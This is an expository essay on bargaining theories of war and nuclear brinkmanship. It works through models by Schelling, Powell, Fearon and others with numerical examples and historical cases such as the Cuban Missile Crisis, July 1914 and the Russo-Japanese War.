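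Part of the danger in the Cuban Missile Crisis came from events that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) describes several. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because of standard alert procedures. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. The United States had hastily turned early-warning radars to face south, and false reports of incoming missiles followed.

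Powell's reading of the crisis relies on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading officials thought nuclear war could occur without either side deliberately starting one. They accepted some risk of such a war and consciously used it to influence the Soviet Union. Trachtenberg doubted that the theory fitted the crisis, because he took it to mean that statesmen would be eager to outbid each other in risk. Richard Betts, who studied a series of nuclear crises, also described Schelling's strategy as one of maximising risk. Powell replies that both misread the theory, because a leader can be very reluctant to raise the risk and still more reluctant to back down. This reply seems right, and if so, Trachtenberg's evidence supports Schelling. The 18 percent in the example is the highest risk a side would accept, and that side would much prefer to win without any risk.

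Khrushchev's decision to give way is harder to explain. The standard account is that he was less willing than Kennedy to let the danger continue. But nobody can observe a leader's critical risk, and if historians infer Khrushchev's resolve from his retreat, the theory would seem to fit whatever he did. The outcome was also less one-sided than it looked at the time. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and in return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Shared danger may therefore have both pushed the leaders towards a settlement within the bargaining range and decided who gained more from it.

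Another, simpler explanation is that the United States had much stronger conventional (non-nuclear) forces around Cuba. In the early models of brinkmanship, this advantage makes almost no difference.

### Military force and nuclear risk

*Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds conventional strength to the model. Using more force makes a state more likely to win on the battlefield but also raises the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a raid has a 70 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, while an invasion has a 95 percent chance of success and a 3 percent chance of nuclear war. With the same payoffs as before, and with failure worth the same as yielding, the raid is worth about 3 and the invasion about 5.7, so the state invades. If the invasion instead carried an 8 percent risk of nuclear war, it would be worth about 0.3, and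 the state would choose the raid.

This is close to the stability–instability paradox. In the traditional version, two states with secure nuclear forces feel freer to fight small wars because neither expects the other to use nuclear weapons. In Powell's version, a sharper trade-off between power and risk makes highly violent conflict less likely and less violent conflict more likely. Powell also finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. The 1999 Kargil War, a limited conflict between India and Pakistan in the mountains of Kashmir, fits this pattern of restraint.

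Limited force can still win concessions, according to *Threading the Needle* (2025), but only if two conditions hold. First, the challenger needs an operation that can succeed within limits on its area, targets, forces and duration. For example, it might avoid bases that the opponent needs for nuclear retaliation. If the operation would fail, the opponent can resist, and if it is too large, it may set off the war that the challenger wants to avoid. Second, the challenger needs a strong second-strike force, so that the opponent cannot credibly threaten to use a small nuclear weapon to reverse its defeat. The limits that keep an operation safe also make it harder to succeed, so opportunities for this kind of coercion should be rare.

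Powell assumes that adding conventional forces always increases the risk of nuclear escalation. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, points out that extra forces can also end a war sooner, leaving less time for accidents, misread signals or attacks on an opponent's nuclear command systems. In his model, a defender first chooses how much to arm, which determines its probability p of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to try to take an asset, and the defender decides whether to fight. The asset matters to both, but neither would deliberately start a nuclear war over it.

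If they fight, two things can end the war. Nuclear war breaks out at a constant rate n, and one side wins conventionally at a rate of α/(p(1 − p)), where α measures how quickly conventional wars end in general. This second rate is lowest when the sides are evenly matched, because equal opponents tend to fight for longer. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is the nuclear rate divided by the sum of the two:

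n / (n + α/(p(1 − p))).

Suppose that n is 0.01 and α is 0.02, with time measured in weeks. In an even fight, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the conventional rate is 0.08 and the chance of nuclear war is 0.01/0.09, or 11 percent. If one side would win nine times in ten, p(1 − p) is 0.09, so the conventional rate rises to about 0.22 and the chance of nuclear war falls to 4 percent. The weekly nuclear danger is the same in both wars, but the even fight lasts about 11 weeks on average and the lopsided one about 4.

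A defender that expects to fight can therefore reduce the danger by moving away from an even match. Nuclear risk is a reason to send even more troops and win quickly if it was going to be much stronger, or to send fewer and lose quickly if it was going to be much weaker. When the sides are close to equal, other effects can matter more, and the model gives no simple rule.

Schram's model also shows when nuclear risk helps to deter an attack. Deterrence works only if the defender is willing to fight and the challenger would rather not. A greater nuclear risk makes war worse for both, so it discourages the challenger but may also make the defender unwilling to resist. Suppose that both sides value the asset at 15, and that each loses 1 per week of fighting and would lose 500 in a nuclear war. Without any nuclear risk, and with α still at 0.02, the defender would fight only if it had at least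 a 70 percent chance of winning, and the challenger would stay away if the defender's chance was at least 30 percent. To deter an attack, the defender must arm until it has a 70 percent chance of winning. If n rises to 0.001, the two thresholds become 80 and 20 percent, so the defender has to arm more heavily.

The result reverses if both sides value the asset at 45. The defender is then willing to fight with only a 10 percent chance of winning, but the challenger stays away only if the defender's chance is at least 90 percent. The same nuclear risk moves these thresholds to 40 and 60 percent, so a 60 percent chance of winning is enough for the defender to deter an attack. Schram suggests that West Germany was like this, since both sides valued it highly. He also suggests that the risk of nuclear war allowed the West to defend it with smaller armies. The Vietnam War may have been more like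 the first example. Using small nuclear weapons there would have raised the risk of a larger nuclear war, and the United States might then have needed even more troops to make the fighting worthwhile.

These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. Only the defender can arm, and Schram acknowledges that some results may fail if the challenger can arm too. Neither side can stop fighting once the war has begun, but Schelling's climbers can step back at any moment, so the model omits much of what he described. The model also doesn't cover the Cuban crisis, in which the nuclear danger arose without a conventional war.

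### Hungary, 1956

Schram uses his model to explain why the Soviet Union acted so forcefully in Hungary. In late October 1956, revolutionaries in Budapest overthrew the communist leadership, and Imre Nagy became prime minister. Soviet leaders first considered negotiating with the new government but changed their minds within days. By 3 November, 30,000 Soviet troops were invading, and eight days later they had crushed the revolution and regained control of the country.

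The Eisenhower administration had spoken publicly of "rolling back" Soviet influence in eastern Europe, and Soviet leaders thought the crisis in Hungary might spread and bring a confrontation with the West. They used a very large force, although one would expect limited force if nuclear risk always encouraged restraint. In Schram's terms, the Soviet Union was defending the old order in Hungary, and the West was a possible challenger that could have supported the revolution. The size of the Soviet force discouraged the West from intervening and meant that the fighting would probably be short if it did.

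When Khrushchev's son later asked him why the Americans had not intervened, he answered that everything had happened so quickly that they possibly had no time. His answer supports the view that speed was useful, but it doesn't show that Soviet leaders were worried about a nuclear accident. A government would want to crush a revolt before foreign help arrived even if nuclear weapons didn't exist, and Schram concedes that states have many reasons to end a revolution quickly.

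Schram sees the same logic in Kashmir in 2019. India abolished the autonomy of its part of the territory, which Pakistan also claims, and sent at least 40,000 extra soldiers and police. This left Pakistan with few options. India's motive is also uncertain, because no record of its leaders' deliberations is available. Both cases are consistent with the model and count against a general rule of restraint, but neither isolates the effect of nuclear risk.

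### Do leaders ever give up control?

Schelling's theory depends on a source of risk that the threatener does not fully control. But somebody has to decide to launch nuclear weapons, and a rational leader would presumably refuse even after a collision at sea or the loss of a plane. Powell raised this objection in 1985, arguing that even a threat that leaves something to chance depends on someone committing an irrational act, so there is no risk if nobody would commit one.

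Pauly and McDermott accept that leaders usually keep this choice but argue that the choice itself is a source of risk. In their version of the cliff, a climber who slips usually lands on a ledge, hurt but still able to decide whether to climb back up or go further down. His decision depends partly on emotions such as fear, humiliation or a desire for revenge, so the other climber can't be sure what he will do. A threat can therefore have some force even if carrying it out would be irrational.

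Anger can make a leader want to retaliate even when retaliation no longer serves any purpose. Diplomats have sometimes invoked such anger in their threats. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, Henry Kissinger warned the Soviet Union not to send troops to the region, and the Soviet ambassador replied that people in Moscow were so angry that they wanted to send troops. In 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, told Iraq's foreign minister that the American people would demand vengeance if Iraq used chemical weapons.

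Ellsberg's calculation can capture part of this argument. If anger or pride makes yielding feel like a loss of 30 instead of 10, critical risk rises from 18 to 36 percent. But people particularly dread dangers that seem uncontrollable, and if a leader's dread makes nuclear war feel twice as bad, critical risk falls below 10 percent. A frightened leader may therefore yield sooner than a calm one, so emotion does not always make a crisis more dangerous. Panic fits the calculation less well, because a leader who panics may not be weighing outcomes at all.

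Leaders may also misjudge the risk itself. Pauly and McDermott cite evidence that people at the top of a hierarchy overestimate their control over events and tend to see an opponent as more united than it is. A government that made this second mistake in 1962 could have concluded that Moscow had deliberately ordered the shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba. Kennedy held back from retaliating, which shows that leaders can stop an accident from growing into a war, but not that every leader would. Pauly and McDermott rely mainly on general psychology and historical examples. They make a good case that emotion adds to uncertainty, but they don't establish how much it contributes to the danger in a nuclear crisis.

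There is less evidence that leaders give up control on purpose. A fully automatic system of retaliation would be the clearest case, and Pauly and McDermott report that the Soviet Union came closest to building one. Leaders have generally resisted giving field officers authority over nuclear weapons. This is a serious objection to any version of the theory in which a leader makes a threat believable by letting someone else decide, but brinkmanship doesn't require leaders to give up that decision. Kennedy kept the decision to launch and still created a risk by ordering the quarantine. A government that tells its pilots to fly dangerously close to foreign aircraft keeps control of its missiles but can't rule out a collision. Schelling thought such flying was the purest real example of his idea. A leader can deliberately enter this kind of situation without knowing quite how dangerous it is,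 so the risk is probably much harder to adjust than the risk set by the die in the chess game.

A leader can also pretend to have lost control of himself. President Nixon tried this in 1969 to force North Vietnam to negotiate. According to his chief of staff, Nixon called this his "madman theory" and wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was obsessed with communism and might do anything when angry. He also had 18 nuclear-armed bombers fly towards Soviet airspace, then turn and circle. The operation created some real danger, since two of the bombers flew unsafely close to each other, but it did not produce the concessions Nixon wanted.

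One difficulty with this tactic is that a victim has little reason to trust a madman's promise to spare him if he complies. But the North Vietnamese do not seem to have believed that Nixon was mad. Nguyen Co Thach, an aide to their chief negotiator, later said they had recognised an attempt to seem unpredictable. They had also noticed that American troops were going home in stages, which made Nixon's stick "smaller and smaller".

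## Why does hidden information about strength and resolve lead to war?

Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything, and they understood why. A government that really would do anything also has trouble being believed, because a bluffer would make the same threats. Fearon based the first of his two explanations of war on this problem.

Fearon argues that private information can explain war only when governments also have a reason to misrepresent it. Historians often attribute wars to miscalculation. They say, for example, that North Korea misjudged American willingness to defend the South in 1950, and that the United States then misjudged China's willingness to defend the North. Fearon accepts that leaders make such mistakes, but he doesn't think ignorance alone can explain them, because a government that doesn't know what another will do can ask. Both sides would gain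 by sharing what they know, since they could then see which settlements lie inside the bargaining range. But each also wants good terms, and can often get better ones by misleading the other about its strength or resolve.

### When both sides expect to win

Harsanyi's argument implies that two fully rational governments can both be optimistic about a war only if they have private information. Suppose that two sides dispute $100 and that each army is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong army beats a weak one 90 percent of the time, and equal armies each have a 50 percent chance of winning. Each side knows only the quality of its own army. A side with a strong army is equally likely to face a strong or a weak one, so it estimates its chance of winning at 70 percent, the average of 50 and 90. If war costs each side $10, that side values fighting at $60. When both armies are strong,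 the two sides together want at least $120, which is more than the $100 in dispute.

The two sides would stop disagreeing if they honestly shared their estimates. If each side learned that the other also put its own chances at 70 percent, it would know that the other's army was strong and would lower its own estimate to 50 percent. Fighting would then be worth $40 to each side, and both would prefer any split between $40 and $60 to fighting. In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved more generally that rational people cannot "agree to disagree", in the sense of openly holding different estimates while each knows that the other is rational.

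A side that refuses a reasonable offer shows some sign of strength, even if the two sides never talk. So if secrets about strength often mattered, diplomatic records should show leaders lowering their estimate of their own chances because an enemy was stubborn. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders very often revise their view of an enemy's resolve. He suggests that the limits of human reasoning may cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do.

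### Demanding more and risking refusal

Blainey thought that states were very unlikely to fight if they agreed about their relative strength. Fearon shows that they still might, because the bargaining range also depends on each side's costs. In his model, A demands a share x of a territory, and B must either accept or go to war. Suppose both know that A would win half the time and that war would cost A 0.1, so A's payoff from fighting is 0.4. Only B knows its own cost, cB. As far as A can tell, it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.4. B would get 1 − x by accepting and 0.5 − cB by fighting, so it fights if

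cB < x − 0.5.

B will always accept a demand of 0.5. If A demands 0.6, B fights if its cost is below 0.1, which has a probability of one in four. In general, the probability of war is (x − 0.5)/0.4, and the probability that B accepts is (0.9 − x)/0.4. A's expected payoff is therefore

0.4 × (x − 0.5)/0.4 + x × (0.9 − x)/0.4.

| A's demand | Chance of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
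| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.500 |

A does best by demanding 0.65. If it asked for 0.01 more, it would gain that amount in the 62.5 percent of cases where B accepts, or 0.00625 on average. But the chance of war would rise by 2.5 percentage points, and A gets 0.4 from war instead of 0.65, so it would also lose 0.00625 on average. The gain and the loss are equal at 0.65, and the loss is larger at any higher demand.

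If A is rational, it will therefore run a 37.5 percent risk of war, even though it could guarantee peace by asking for half. When B refuses, it is also making its best choice. Yet in every such war, both sides would have preferred an even split to fighting.

The risk of war depends on A's costs and on how uncertain A is about B's. If war cost A 0.2, it would demand 0.6, and the risk would fall to 25 percent. If war cost A 0.4, it would demand only half, and there would be no war. The risk also disappears if A's cost is still 0.1 but A knows that B's is between 0.1 and 0.3. B's average cost is unchanged, but A now does best to demand 0.6, which B will accept.

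### Why asking does not help

Suppose B can make a statement before A chooses its demand. If B's cost is only 0.05, it will fight rather than accept a demand of 0.65, and both sides would gain if A knew this. But if A responded to the claim "our costs are low" by demanding only 0.55, a B whose cost was 0.3 would make the same claim, because it would also rather give up less. Every B would say whatever led to the smallest demand, so A would learn nothing and go back to demanding 0.65. Game theorists call such costless statements cheap talk. Fearon proved that in this model cheap talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not choose its demand at random.

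A government may therefore believe a bluff or doubt a real threat. Slantchev's *Military Threats* gives an example of a successful bluff. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French let him take the territory because they thought he would probably fight if they resisted. He would have backed down. In 1939 Britain and France were willing to fight, but this did not prevent war.

Talk can matter in other settings, such as when a state expects many similar disputes and wants to protect a reputation for honesty. In Fearon's model, B's words could only persuade A to ask for less, but a state that feels threatened may also build arms, look for new allies or strike first. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, allows for such responses and finds that cheap talk can then change what an adversary believes. Presumably this is because a hostile statement now carries a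 risk, which gives a state with little interest in the dispute a reason to keep quiet.

### July 1914

Fearon uses the weeks before the First World War to show how leaders discount warnings. In early July 1914, German leaders secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A Russian government that intended to stay out of the war would also have had good reason to issue such a warning.

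The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, worried about the same problem. On 26 July, as reports arrived that Britain might join France and Russia, he told his assistant that the British and French might mistake German mobilisation for a bluff and answer it with a bluff of their own.

Bethmann also hid how strongly Germany supported Austria's plan, because revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor. He might then have lost the support of the Social Democrats at home and turned British opinion further against him. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, and pretended to go along with a peace conference proposed by the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. As a result, Grey may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany would have found it much harder to back down.

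Fearon's account explains why Russia's accurate warnings failed and why Germany didn't ask Russia whether it would fight. The evidence also fits wishful thinking, since leaders who hoped Russia would stay out had a motive to dismiss even believable warnings. Fearon thinks that fear of Russia's growing power made Berlin more willing to risk war, so he doesn't treat the crisis as a pure case of hidden information.

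### Sinking costs and tying hands

To be believed, a resolved state must send a costly signal, an act that a less resolved or weaker state would find too burdensome to imitate. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, signing an alliance and making it politically damaging at home to back down.

A threat that brings a risk of war can partly serve this purpose, as Slantchev shows with a small calculation. Suppose a challenger thinks the value a defender places on a territory is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The defender makes a threat whenever the value is above 0.5, but would fight only if it is above 0.75. Before any threat, the challenger puts the chance that the defender would fight at 25 percent. A threat rules out values below 0.5, so the chance rises to 50 percent, which means half of the threats are still bluffs.

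Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares two ways a leader can make a threat more credible. He can sink costs by spending money he won't get back whatever happens next, for example on moving troops. Or he can tie his hands by arranging to suffer a penalty only if he fails to carry out the threat, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet.

A simplified example shows how the two differ. A defender will lose a territory unless it makes a threat. The territory is worth $100 to a resolved defender and $20 to an unresolved one. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it $20, so fighting is worth $30 to the resolved defender and −$10 to the unresolved one, which would rather give the territory up. The challenger doesn't know which defender she faces. There is a 30 percent chance she is willing to fight even if she is sure the defender will too. Otherwise,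 she gives way if she expects the defender to fight.

If the defender can only sink costs, an unresolved defender that bluffed successfully would keep the territory 70 percent of the time and back down otherwise, so bluffing is worth up to $14 to it. A resolved defender can prove its resolve by spending slightly more than $14. It can expect about $65 after this expense, and the unresolved defender gives up the territory.

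Suppose instead that the defender can make a public pledge that would cost it $15 to break. The resolved defender never breaks its pledge, so it pays nothing and expects $79. But the unresolved defender can make the pledge too. It would then lose $15 by backing down and only $10 by fighting, so its threat to fight is now credible. It keeps the territory 70 percent of the time and fights the rest of the time, which is worth $11 on average. The challenger learns nothing from the pledge about how much the defender values the territory, but she can be sure that the defender will fight.

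Neither kind of defender bluffs with either kind of signal. If the two kinds of defender are equally likely, the average payoff is about $33 with sunk costs and $45 with tied hands, but tying hands doubles the chance of war from 15 to 30 percent. In half of the wars that follow a pledge, the defender would have given up the territory peacefully if it had been unable to bind itself. In Fearon's more general model, leaders also never bluff, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

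Few real signals fit either type exactly. Slantchev suggests that American nuclear missiles in Western Europe during the Cold War may have been close to a pure sunk cost, since they were expensive to keep there and would hardly have affected the outcome of an all-out nuclear war. Mobilisation also costs money, but it improves a state's chances in battle and so makes it more willing to fight. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev models both effects together and finds that bluffing becomes possible again. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds signals whose cost comes in instalments and signals whose cost can later be reduced.

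### The price of backing down

The best-known way for a leader to tie his hands is through audience costs, the political damage he suffers at home if he makes a threat and then backs down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the more damage a leader suffers by backing down.

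For example, suppose that war is worth −10 to each of two governments, and that backing down carries no penalty on the first day. If audience costs rise by 5 a week for the first government and by 1 a week for the second, then after two weeks the first will prefer war to backing down, while the second will do so only after ten. Between those dates, the first government will no longer back down, but the second still loses less by retreating than by fighting. If the crisis lasted beyond the tenth week, both would prefer to fight, although either would have backed down at the start.

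In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon suggests that democracies can therefore signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states. The visible balance of military power has no direct effect once a crisis has begun, presumably because each side took it into account before entering. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) points out that a country may be willing to back down at a large audience cost only if it expects the peace that follows to last.

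*Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* offers one explanation for why citizens would punish a leader for avoiding a war. In its model, citizens who care only about results still do best to punish any leader who starts a crisis and then backs down. This presumably discourages leaders from starting crises they don't intend to see through.

To tie a leader's hands, audience costs must make backing down worse than war. Slantchev doubts that injured national honour often outweighs the deaths and destruction of a war. Some leaders have been punished severely for giving way. In 1494 Piero de' Medici, the ruler of Florence, publicly opposed the passage of a French army through Tuscany, then went secretly to the French king and accepted all his demands. A crowd threw stones at him when he came home. The city banished his family and plundered its property,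 but then submitted to the king anyway.

A convincing signal can also provoke a war. In 1959 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had to disclose to Parliament his correspondence with China about their disputed border. He presented the dispute as a matter of national honour and falsely said that the army was ready to expel the Chinese. When he invited the Chinese premier to talks in 1960, his critics were outraged. Slantchev argues that the Chinese gave up on talks and attacked in October 1962 because they believed Nehru could not negotiate. Nehru had bound himself to a position that China would not accept, and convincing the Chinese of this made war more likely.

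Leaders seem to know this danger. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, presents hand-tying as Schelling's answer to the problem of how the United States could credibly threaten war to defend distant interests after 1945. But according to Slantchev, the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing looked for threats of this kind in a set of historical crises and found no unambiguous example. Slantchev thinks leaders usually want to keep the final choice between war and peace for themselves.

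### Japan's secret in 1904

In the dispute between Russia and Japan over Korea and Manchuria, the private information was mainly about strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. At the council that decided on war in February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Suppose that Russia put its own chances at 90 percent and that war would cost each side a tenth of what was at stake. Russia would have insisted on at least 80 percent of the disputed interests and Japan on at least 40 percent.

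The Tsar didn't want a war in Asia, which he and his advisers saw as an expensive diversion. But they made no real concessions during the negotiations of 1903, because they thought Japan was too weak to attack and would have to settle for less. Japan's leaders had better information. Their intelligence service had clearly shown them Russia's weaknesses in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own army.

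Fearon notes that nearly all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. Japan might therefore have gained by correcting Russia's mistake, but it had no good way to do so. Russia had no reason to believe a Japanese claim to have an excellent army. Japan could have been more convincing by explaining how it planned to win, but the plan depended on striking first, and revealing it would have let Russia prepare for the attack.

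Secrecy explains why Japan could not easily correct the Russian estimate, but it is less clear that it produced the estimate. One historian whom Fearon cites writes that many Russians derided the Japanese military, although he thinks Japanese concealment may have contributed to this attitude. A fully rational Russian government would have allowed for the possibility that an army it knew little about was better than it looked, so overconfidence probably explains part of the mistake.

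### Would another procedure keep the peace?

The 37.5 percent risk of war arises from a procedure in which A makes one demand and B must accept it or fight. Baliga and Sjöström report work by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay showing that another procedure can guarantee peace if the only secret is how costly each side would find a war. A mediator proposes to divide the territory in proportion to each side's known chance of winning, which in the example means half each. B accepts however costly it would find a war, and A also prefers half to its payoff of 0.4 from fighting. But A can expect 0.556 if it makes its own demand, so it has no reason to invite a mediator if it can move first.

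The political scientists Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar (2008) also questioned the take-it-or-leave-it procedure. They found that when the side receiving a demand can make a counter-offer, private information may delay an agreement rather than lead to war.

Secrets about military strength are harder to deal with, as the example of the two armies shows. Suppose war costs each side $10 and some procedure always divides the $100 peacefully. A side with a weak army could behave exactly as if its army were strong, so the procedure must give a side the same share on average whether its army is strong or weak. The two average shares add up to $100, so at least one side can expect no more than $50. But if that side's army is strong, it values fighting at $60 and will refuse to take part in the procedure.

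A bargaining procedure can offer a side with a strong army more only if the larger share comes with a risk of war that a side with a weak army would not take. Fey and Ramsay conclude that no procedure can guarantee peace in such cases, even if the sides could sign a binding treaty. The problem disappears if war is costly enough. In the example, a cost of $20 each would lower a strong side's payoff from fighting to $50, so it would accept an even split.

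A state may fight to demonstrate its strength or resolve if it cannot prove them any other way. Fearon suggests that a rising power may seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise. A small nation such as the Finns or the Chechens may fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to subdue. If a war begins because states lack this information, the fighting should reveal it and a settlement should follow.

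## Why do states fight even when each knows what the other can do?

If private information causes wars, war should become less likely as each side learns the other's strength and aims. Powell argues that the reverse happened in Europe in the 1930s, and that private information is a poor explanation for the outbreak of war in 1939.

In the usual models of private information, a state that knows what its rival would accept always prefers to concede it. Suppose that A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war over $100, and that war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A's expected payoff from fighting is 70 percent of the remaining $80, or $56. If B concedes $56, it keeps $44, whereas it would expect only $24 from fighting. Conceding leaves B better off by the $20 that war would destroy, however strong A is. Applied to 1939, these models imply that Britain and France would have satisfied Hitler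 if they had known his demands, and that they fought because they had offered too little.

British policy fits this account at first. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought it might be the first step in an eastward expansion but warned against rushing to conclusions. Throughout the decade, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, hoping to find one that would satisfy Germany. But Britain became more ready to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British government became increasingly sure that it was unwilling to give him what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

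Hitler was also uncertain about Britain. On 25 August 1939 he ordered an attack on Poland for the next day, then cancelled it within four hours after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. On 31 August he still expected Britain and France to hold back. Powell concedes that Hitler would probably not have forced the crisis that spring if he had known that Britain would stand firm, but thinks his uncertainty affected only the date of the war. In November 1937 Hitler had said that Germany must solve its "problem of space" by 1943–45 at the latest, and he already saw Britain as an obstacle. When Britain refused to negotiate in the summer of 1940, Hitler knew that it would not give way, but he still ordered an air offensive and preparations for an invasion.

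Hitler's willingness to attack Britain in 1940 does not prove that he would have fought a stronger Britain and France with full knowledge of their resolve, because by then France had fallen and he considered Britain's military position hopeless. The evidence about Britain is more convincing. Its government decided to fight because of what it had found out, which is hard to explain with a theory that attributes war only to what governments don't know.

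### When one side is growing stronger

Powell studies models in which neither side has any secrets, and war can still occur because of commitment problems. The best-known case is preventive war, which a side begins because it expects to be weaker later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way.

Suppose that A and B share benefits worth $100 a year. If they fight this year, A has a 40 percent chance of winning, but from next year its chance will be 70 percent. War permanently destroys a fifth of the benefits, and the winner takes the rest. If they fight now, B can expect 60 percent of $80, or $48 a year, and A can expect $32. Both would prefer splitting the $100 evenly forever to fighting.

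But A cannot bind itself to an even split. From next year it could expect $56 a year by fighting, so it will accept no less than that, and B will get at most $44. Suppose B values each year at 95 percent of the one before, so that $1 a year for ever, starting now, is worth $20. Fighting now would bring B $48 a year, which is worth $960. Even if A gives B the whole $100 this year to make up for the smaller share later, waiting is worth at most $936 to B. B therefore attacks, although both sides know exactly how strong the other is and will be.

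If A's chance were going to rise only to 60 percent, A could insist on no more than $48 a year. B could then keep up to $52, more than the $48 it expects from war.

Powell's general condition compares the shift in power with the surplus from peace, meaning what the two sides save by not fighting. Let V be the value today of all present and future benefits, and let FA(t) and FB(t) be the two sides' payoffs from fighting in year t. Let w be the weight that each side gives to next year compared with this one (0.95 in the example). If each year's benefits are worth 1, the most that A can credibly offer B is

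1 + w[V − FA(t+1)].

The first term is everything available this year, and the second is whatever A will not be able to claim by force from next year on. B fights if FB(t) is larger than this. Since V equals 1 + wV, the condition for war can be rearranged as

wFA(t+1) − FA(t) > V − [FA(t) + FB(t)].

When the amount A can secure by fighting grows within one period by more than the surplus from peace, no promise that A would keep is good enough for B.

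If both sides are very patient, so that w is close to 1, the condition becomes much simpler. With d for the share that war destroys and Δ for the rise in A's chance of winning, war is certain when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

When war destroys 20 percent of everything (d = 0.2), a rise in power from 40 to 70 percent gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2. A rise from 40 to 60 percent gives only 0.16. The rise must be more than 25 percentage points for the result to exceed 0.2. If war destroyed half of everything, no rise in power could be large enough.

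Below the dividing line, peace depends on who gets the surplus that comes from not fighting. In this version of the model, the declining state, B, makes the offers, so it keeps the whole surplus. If A could instead dictate terms once its chance of winning reached 60 percent, it would leave B only the $32 a year that B could then get by fighting. A patient B would rather fight now for $48. Bargaining power therefore protects a declining state, and a rising state known to drive a hard bargain is more likely to provoke an attack.

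A slow shift in power is safer because the rising state has more time to compensate the declining one. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 40 to 55 percent next year and reaches 70 percent only the year after. A can now give B the full $100 for two years instead of one. A has no reason to fight in the second year because its chances are about to improve again. Waiting is now worth up to $989 to B, more than the $960 it would get from war. The slower shift helps only because B values later years less than earlier ones. A government that valued the distant future as much as the present would have the same reason to fight however long the 30-point rise took.

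Baliga and Sjöström consider other ways to avoid war. The rising state could borrow from a third party to pay its rival more now, but it might be unable to commit to repaying the loan. Threatening to punish a broken promise does not help, because a state that loses the war no longer exists to carry out the threat. A declining state might do better to build up its own forces and prevent the shift in power. A rising state can also try to limit its own growth. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it.

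Some shifts in power are deliberate, as when a state develops a new weapon. Its rival could offer generous terms in exchange for restraint, but in a model by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that Baliga and Sjöström describe, such a deal may fail if the rival has only imperfect evidence of whether the state is developing the weapon. A very patient state has the most to gain by cheating, because the cost of the programme is temporary and the increase in power is permanent. The rival may then attack on suspicion.

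### Fear of the later peace

Fearon points out that a declining state may start a preventive war even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, which is how people often explain such wars. Once the rising state is strong, it will still find war costly and can get what it wants by bargaining. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept. Neither side needs to be greedy or to doubt the other's intentions.

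Fearon finds this kind of fear among German and Austrian leaders in 1914. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which they thought would threaten Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia might have gained by promising restraint. But the promise would have been hard to monitor, and once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a somewhat more aggressive policy anyway. Such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

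Fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk war, but it does not explain the war by itself. Fearon notes that at the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria impose its will on Serbia. They would have been unlikely to hope for this if they had already decided to fight Russia before it grew too strong.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

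A state may also fear an attack within days or hours. A pre-emptive war is one begun to gain the advantage of striking first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into such a war. He later included the paper as a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980, new edition).

A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, or that the man thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. It seems a small fear could grow with each step of this reasoning until one of them fires.

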